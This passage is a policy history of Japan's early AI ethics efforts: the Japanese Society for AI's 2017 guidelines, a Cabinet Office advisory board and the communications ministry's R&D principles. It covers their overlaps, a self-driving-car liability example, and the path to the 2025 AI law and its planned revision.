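Ema was more reserved. At the same meeting she distinguished the ethics of researchers, the ethics of AI (how people should develop and govern it, and how it affects society) and ethical AI (machines that behave morally). She placed the guidelines mostly under the ethics of researchers, and Matsuo noted that Article 9 belonged under ethical AI. A year later she attributed Article 9 to researchers' desire to create humanlike AI. She thought people needed to consider closely what a "quasi-member" of society would be, especially when many humans still lack sufficient rights.

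The association cannot expel an AI system that was never a member, so in practice any duty under Article 9 falls on people. If the article sets a condition for entry into society, the duty falls on whoever decides a system's standing. For instance, a parliament debating legal personhood for robots could refuse it to any machine that cannot keep the rules. On this reading, the article does not apply to software that nobody proposes to treat as a member of society, which in 2017 was practically all software.

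Developers could also read Article 9 as a list of design requirements. Some of the guidelines would carry over well, since a system can protect personal information, avoid false claims, admit its limits and warn of danger. Others would not. Article 8 would have the machine constantly work to improve itself, although the committee had identified self-modifying intelligence as what people feared in its own 2016 article. Article 5 raises a harder problem because it makes members responsible for controlling AI, but a system that followed the guidelines "in the same manner" as a member would have to refuse a member's harmful order. The guidelines do not settle whether the member's control or the system's refusal should prevail, and they contain no test of whether a system complies. Article 9 is more useful as a subject for debate, which is how the committee presented it, than as a rule.

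*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* is more critical. It notes that science fiction is a common way in Japan to interest the public in robots while emphasising their benefits over their risks. It also reads Article 9 as assuming that the line between humans and AI as ethical subjects is porous and will eventually disappear. Matsuo's explanation supports the first point better than the second, since it leaves open whether a machine could be a member of society at all.

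### The missing word

The same author's main complaint is about how the society handled the cover scandal. The guidelines had at first seemed to promise action to prevent a repeat, but the final text mentions neither sexism nor gender discrimination. The author argues that the society treated the scandal as a failure of communication, as if the public had misunderstood AI researchers, when critics had a legitimate concern about the researchers' own attitudes. The author sees the guidelines as part of a wider pattern of "ethics-washing" in Japan, in which statements of principle replace practical change.

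Matsuo described the committee's purpose differently, writing that it wanted to understand the various voices in society and keep up a dialogue with the public. Matsuo called the guidelines a preliminary step "expressing what is obvious", namely that the society does research for the public's benefit, and quoted Tutiya's remark that researchers first had to make known that they were not mad scientists. The statement dates the committee to 2014 but does not mention the cover. Ema told APF Canada in 2020 that the society had established the committee after the controversy over the cover.

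The criticism is accurate, and the drafting history makes it stronger. The June 2016 draft named sex among the grounds on which researchers must not discriminate, and the committee later took the word out. Matsuo's statement gives no reason for the change. The general rule on fairness in Article 4 still covers discrimination against women, and the committee may simply have preferred a short text. But given its history, the society had good reason to keep the list. The list might not have prevented another such cover, though, because the articles deal with how members develop and use AI, and the cover was an editorial decision.

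The society addressed gender and diversity in other documents. JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Anti-Harassment Policy* lists gender first among the attributes it protects and includes the use of sexually offensive images in public spaces as harassment. It applies to the society's events, including the annual conference of June 2026. In February 2021, the ethics committee published a report on a symposium about diversity and inclusion among AI researchers.

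### What force do the guidelines have?

The guidelines have very little formal force, as the text provides for no complaints, investigations or penalties. Matsuo wrote that there was no immediate plan to check whether papers submitted to the society, or individual research projects, conformed to them. If most members and most of the public wanted a practical procedure, the committee would review the text with them. The anti-harassment policy goes further, since the directors form a committee to consider a response each time a relevant issue arises.

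The lack of penalties is a weakness, but the articles are also too vague to be a good basis for punishment. A member could hardly know in advance what counts as insufficient effort to make AI equally available to humanity. The guidelines can still give a member who refuses an assignment or warns of a danger a professional standard to cite, but they provide no procedure for doing so.

Under the Japanese text, the committee meets when necessary to interpret or review the guidelines, and the directors must approve the result. The 2017 text appears to remain in place. JSAI's list of committee news from August 2021 to June 2026 includes no revision, and the committee's website still has a standing page for the guidelines.

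The committee has dealt with newer questions through other means. It has given awards for work on ELSI, and in April 2023 it posted the society's message on large generative models. On 29 May 2025 it held a conference session on how people and AI should live together in 2050, a subject close to Article 9's. In June 2026 it posted recommendations for the society's fortieth anniversary.

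## Where did the three efforts overlap, and how was the work divided?

| | The board | The ministry | The society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | The minister of state for science and technology policy | The ministry's policy research institute | The society's ethics committee |
| Addressee | Researchers, officials, companies, teachers and users | AI developers in any country | The society's own members |
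| Subject | AI's effects on daily life, law, work and education | Principles for developing AI that connects to networks | Professional conduct |
| Time horizon | Existing technology and the near future | The 2020s to the 2040s | The present, apart from the article on AI's own conduct |
| Product | Report, March 2017 | Takamatsu proposal, April 2016; 2017 draft guidelines, July 2017 | Guidelines, February 2017 |
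| Binding force | None | None | None; no penalties |
| Audience abroad | Foreign officials and scholars, for their information | G7 and OECD governments, which the ministry wanted to agree on principles | No particular audience; an English version followed in May 2017 |

The three bodies were less separate than these columns suggest. They shared drafts, officials and above all members.

### Presentations and citations

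The ministry presented the 2016 conference's work at the board's first meeting, a month after Takamatsu, according to the Cabinet Office's slides on the board's origins. The ministry also sent an observer to the board. At the board's last meeting, Masaki Fukuda, from the ministry's policy research institute, reported on the Conference. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Fukuda mentioned that Hideo Fuseda, a Cabinet Office official in the board's secretariat, had been an observer at the 2016 conference. The Cabinet Office was still sending an observer to the Conference in October 2017.

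The board and the ministry kept each other informed but did not draft together. Fukuda told the board about the planned principle of collaboration and the idea of separate guidelines for users. This was eleven days before the ministry's public consultation closed and six months before the draft came out, so the board could in theory have influenced the text. But the minutes record no reply from any member, and the board's own report was almost finished.

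They also appeared together abroad. In November 2016 the ministry co-hosted an OECD forum on the economic and social implications of AI, where Harayama spoke and Japanese participants presented the discussion on R&D guidelines.

Matsuo linked the board with the society and had earlier shared the society's draft code with the board. At the last meeting, Matsuo announced that a slightly improved version would follow soon, and the society published the approved guidelines less than six weeks later. Matsuo had also just returned from a conference at Asilomar in California, where leading AI researchers had spent three days discussing technology and ethics. Matsuo thought their discussion was very close to the board's.

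The board's draft report described the work of both other bodies. Shimpo pointed out that one paragraph implied that a study group on robot law was part of the society, when it belonged to a different association. The board's R&D findings relied on the ministry's principles and the ethical rules of academic societies, but the society's guidelines cite neither the board nor the ministry.

### Shared members

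Five of the board's twelve members had also belonged to the 2016 conference: Arisa Ema, Shinya Ouchi, Fumio Shimpo, Yutaka Matsuo and Masazumi Wakatabe. Their full names appear in both the board's list and the ministry's briefing. Ema and Matsuo took part in all three efforts, as they were also on the society's ethics committee.

The overlap with the Conference is harder to establish. The ministry's minutes of October 2017 record the appointment of a Professor Yanagawa from the University of Tokyo's graduate school of economics, where Noriyuki Yanagawa is a professor. They also list a Shimpo and a Suzuki among those present, by surname only. Shimpo is probably the lawyer, given his earlier membership. Suzuki is plausibly the board's Shoko Suzuki, since she belonged to a research group on AI in society with Hiroshi Nakagawa and a Nakagawa attended the same meeting, but the surname is one of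 the most common in Japan.

The three groups shared many members, so agreement between their texts is weaker evidence than it seems. If all three texts include privacy, that does not amount to three independent judgments that privacy matters. The differences are more informative, because the same people accepted different priorities when a different body convened them.

### Common concerns and separate ones

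All three bodies dealt with privacy, safety and accountability, but they meant somewhat different things by them. On privacy, the ministry wanted developers to protect the home and the body as well as personal data, whereas the society mainly asked its members to handle personal information as the law requires. The board wanted to balance privacy with the use of big data. Shimpo thought the board's draft still missed the most important problem, profiling, in which AI systems infer things about people from their data, for instance to predict crime. He also reminded the board that Japanese law contained no right to be forgotten or to move one's data to another service, so the board could only present these as matters for international discussion.

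The three efforts sought accountability for different purposes. The board wanted to know how an AI system had reached a judgment because courts and insurers would otherwise have trouble dividing responsibility. The ministry wanted developers to explain their systems so that users and others affected would accept them. The society treated accountability as a matter of personal honesty about what one's AI could not do.

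The board was not the only effort to consider employment and education. The 2016 conference had drawn up twenty tasks for the future, which included changes to labour law, reform of education and the redistribution of income, with a basic income as one possibility. The ministry had therefore seen the same problems as the board, but it chose to write principles for developers, and these left the problems out because developers could have done little about them.

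The control of networked systems was the ministry's concern, but Hashimoto raised it at the board's last meeting. He considered a system that turns data into a judgment fairly harmless, but worried about autonomous systems that act on their judgments, share the experience with other systems and learn faster than their designers foresaw. Such a system might become impossible to trace. Arai answered that the board could ask companies for some transparency in their products, but not for an account of everything that might happen once a product was connected to others. She wanted to leave that to separate research. Hashimoto's worry deserved more of the board's time, given that systems of this kind are now in wide use.

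Only the society gave individual researchers duties of professional conduct, such as warning the public of dangers. The ministry went further than the board on misuse. Its 2016 conference listed malware and the use of autonomous weapons by terrorists among the risks.

### A death that nobody can explain

Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, and afterwards nobody can reconstruct why it did not stop.

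The board would have treated this mainly as a question for lawmakers, insurers and manufacturers. It wanted them to divide responsibility clearly in advance and arrange insurance for what remained. In a footnote to its draft, the board asked whether a legal system based on responsibility could deal with almost exactly this case, the rare accident that people cannot understand. Ouchi thought the footnote should be more precise. He saw the problem as deciding what a person must have done to be held responsible, which is hard if nobody knows what went wrong.

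Hayashi wanted the footnote to make clear that it was about the future. Arai disagreed, because every company planning cars that drive themselves under set conditions without human supervision was already struggling with the problem. Two manufacturers' cars might behave differently in the same situation because they had learned from different data, and the developers might not know it. She therefore thought product liability was more relevant than drivers' compulsory insurance, since drivers cannot know how the car works. Hayashi expected both to play a part.

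The ministry's principles concern the developer, and mostly the time before the accident. Under the more detailed version of June 2016, the developer should have kept records of the car's operation, avoided "black box" algorithms, reduced inherent hazards and assessed the risk of losing control. After the accident, the developer should explain the system to those affected, including the pedestrian's family. If nobody can reconstruct the accident, the developer has arguably failed on transparency. This is less clear under the 2017 draft guidelines, because the ministry then asked only for what was reasonable given the technology. At the Conference's meeting in October 2017, a member named Iwamoto suggested that there should at least be a log of how an AI system was operating, even if nobody can tell why it made a decision. Iwamoto also expected it to be hard to divide responsibility between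 the developer, the user and whoever supplied the data.

The society's guidelines apply to the engineers who built the car, if they are members. They should have accepted responsibility for its safety and control, checked its results and told users honestly about its limits. Once they learn of a danger, they should warn the public, even if their employer would rather wait.

These demands fit together quite well. An honest engineer and a good log would make it much easier to divide responsibility as the board wanted. Yet the pedestrian's family could not enforce any of the demands and would have to rely on ordinary liability law, which is still unsettled for AI. In June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that a guide to civil liability for the use of AI, published that April, drew on too few cases to help companies plan their services. The federation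 wanted the government to reduce liability for companies that follow official guidelines. This would help careful companies but leave the family with less unless somebody else paid, which brings back Arai's question about whose insurance it is.

### Was the division planned?

In January 2017 Hirano, who led the Conference's subcommittee on R&D principles, showed a chart of the government's work on AI's social, economic, ethical and legal issues. It had two tracks, with the Cabinet Office working from the viewpoint of "technology/innovation" and the ministry from that of "AI networking". Other labels covered information sharing, cooperation with an industry group, and contributions to the G7 and the OECD, but none named the society.

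The chart shows that at least one leading participant regarded the two tracks as distinct and connected. But Hirano drew it when the board had only one meeting left, so it may describe how the work had turned out rather than how anyone had planned it. Despite their different viewpoints, both tracks covered ethics and law, so their tasks were not fully separate.

The Cabinet's IT strategy of May 2016 suggests that the work was not strictly divided. Its attached timetable assigned the work on international principles jointly to the ministry and the Cabinet Office for fiscal years 2016 to 2021, without naming a lead. The Cabinet Office thus formally had a share in the principles as well as in the ethical, legal and social questions, but it left the principles to the ministry, which had drafted eight of them before the board first met.

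The evidence is better for a plan in which the board would survey the issues and the ministries would then act on them. Tsuruho, the minister responsible for the board, said at its last meeting that the results would go into the government's next annual science strategy and from there into detailed work by the ministries. Harayama's reason for not addressing proposals to particular ministries was that several board members were already involved in those ministries' work.

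Three other offices also reported at that meeting, and their accounts support her:

- The intellectual property office had concluded that works created autonomously by AI had no protection under existing law. It had set up a committee on the matter in October 2016, with Hayashi and Yanagawa as members.
- The education ministry was paying for research on AI and society. It had received 67 proposals and accepted eleven, including projects led by Ema and Shimpo. Its official thought this funding could be a means of acting on the board's proposals.
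- The IT strategy office was coordinating the government's plans for self-driving cars, including changes to traffic law. Its official, Ichikawa, found it interesting that discussions of AI never settled whether they concerned the next two or three years or a dream of 2030. His office needed rules for 2020 or 2025.

The communications ministry had also limited its task. Fukuda reported that it was considering only guidelines common to all sectors, which would leave rules for cars or hospitals to others. This is the clearest division of work in the minutes, but it divides the ministry's work from that of other regulators rather than from the board's.

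None of these statements assigns ethics and society to the board and developers to the ministry. That division most likely resulted from the order of events and from shared members who knew what both bodies were doing. Officials may have agreed on it informally, since Fuseda had followed both sides, but neither the minutes nor the Cabinet's decisions record an agreement.

The society's role was even less planned. Its ethics committee had already existed for more than a year when the government used its science plan to encourage academic societies to write guidelines, and the committee had its own reasons for writing a code.

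### From three texts to one law

Within the government, this division of work lasted about two years. The Cabinet Office convened a new council to write the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which came out in 2019. Its seven principles cover education and fair competition as well as privacy, security and accountability, and so combine matters that the board and the ministry had treated separately.

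Osamu Sudo chaired both the council and the ministry's Conference. According to the Cabinet Office's list of April 2023, the council's members included Hirano, Ema, Matsuo and the legal scholar Takehiro Ohya, all of whom had been on the 2016 conference. The list was made four years after the principles, so it does not prove that each of them helped write the text, but it does show that the Cabinet Office was now relying on the ministry's experts for the kind of work it had once left to the ministry.

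The AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 then combined the guidance for developers and users in one voluntary document. In the car example, it would apply to both the manufacturer and a taxi company that ran the car.

In 2025 the government added an AI law meant to promote innovation while dealing with risks. According to the Cabinet Office's page on the law, it took partial effect on 4 June and full effect on 1 September, when the rules on a new AI Strategy Headquarters also came into force. Matsuo and Ema stayed involved, Matsuo as chair of the government's AI Strategy Council and Ema as a member.

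The law provides for a basic plan. The government adopted the first in December 2025 and published a draft revision about six months later because the technology was advancing so fast, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's draft of 10 July groups the plan's measures under four headings: using AI, developing it, governing it, and changing society to suit it. The last covers much of the board's old subject. In the June draft, which the Japan Association of New Economy quotes, the government wanted to rethink institutions on the assumption that AI acts autonomously, and to strengthen people's ability to judge and take responsibility. It also planned to reconsider the Social Principles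 of 2019.

The June draft also names the offices responsible for each measure and marks one as the lead. The Cabinet Office, for example, leads the review of the AI law. The work was divided among ministries in 2016 too, but that year's timetable did not mark lead offices.

None of the three early texts was binding, and this last common feature may also be about to change. On 10 July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had presented the eight principles at Takamatsu, promised an active review of the AI law, partly so that the government could evaluate highly capable AI, according to remarks published by her office. In October the chief cabinet secretary asked the responsible minister to proceed with the review, according to the office's account of a new council on AI and digital reform.

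*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of revisions to the AI law on 11 November. Under the draft, companies whose AI performs above a certain level would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties. The present law allows the government only to investigate, guide and advise. If parliament passes such rules, some developers will have legal duties where the ministry had asked only for voluntary effort.
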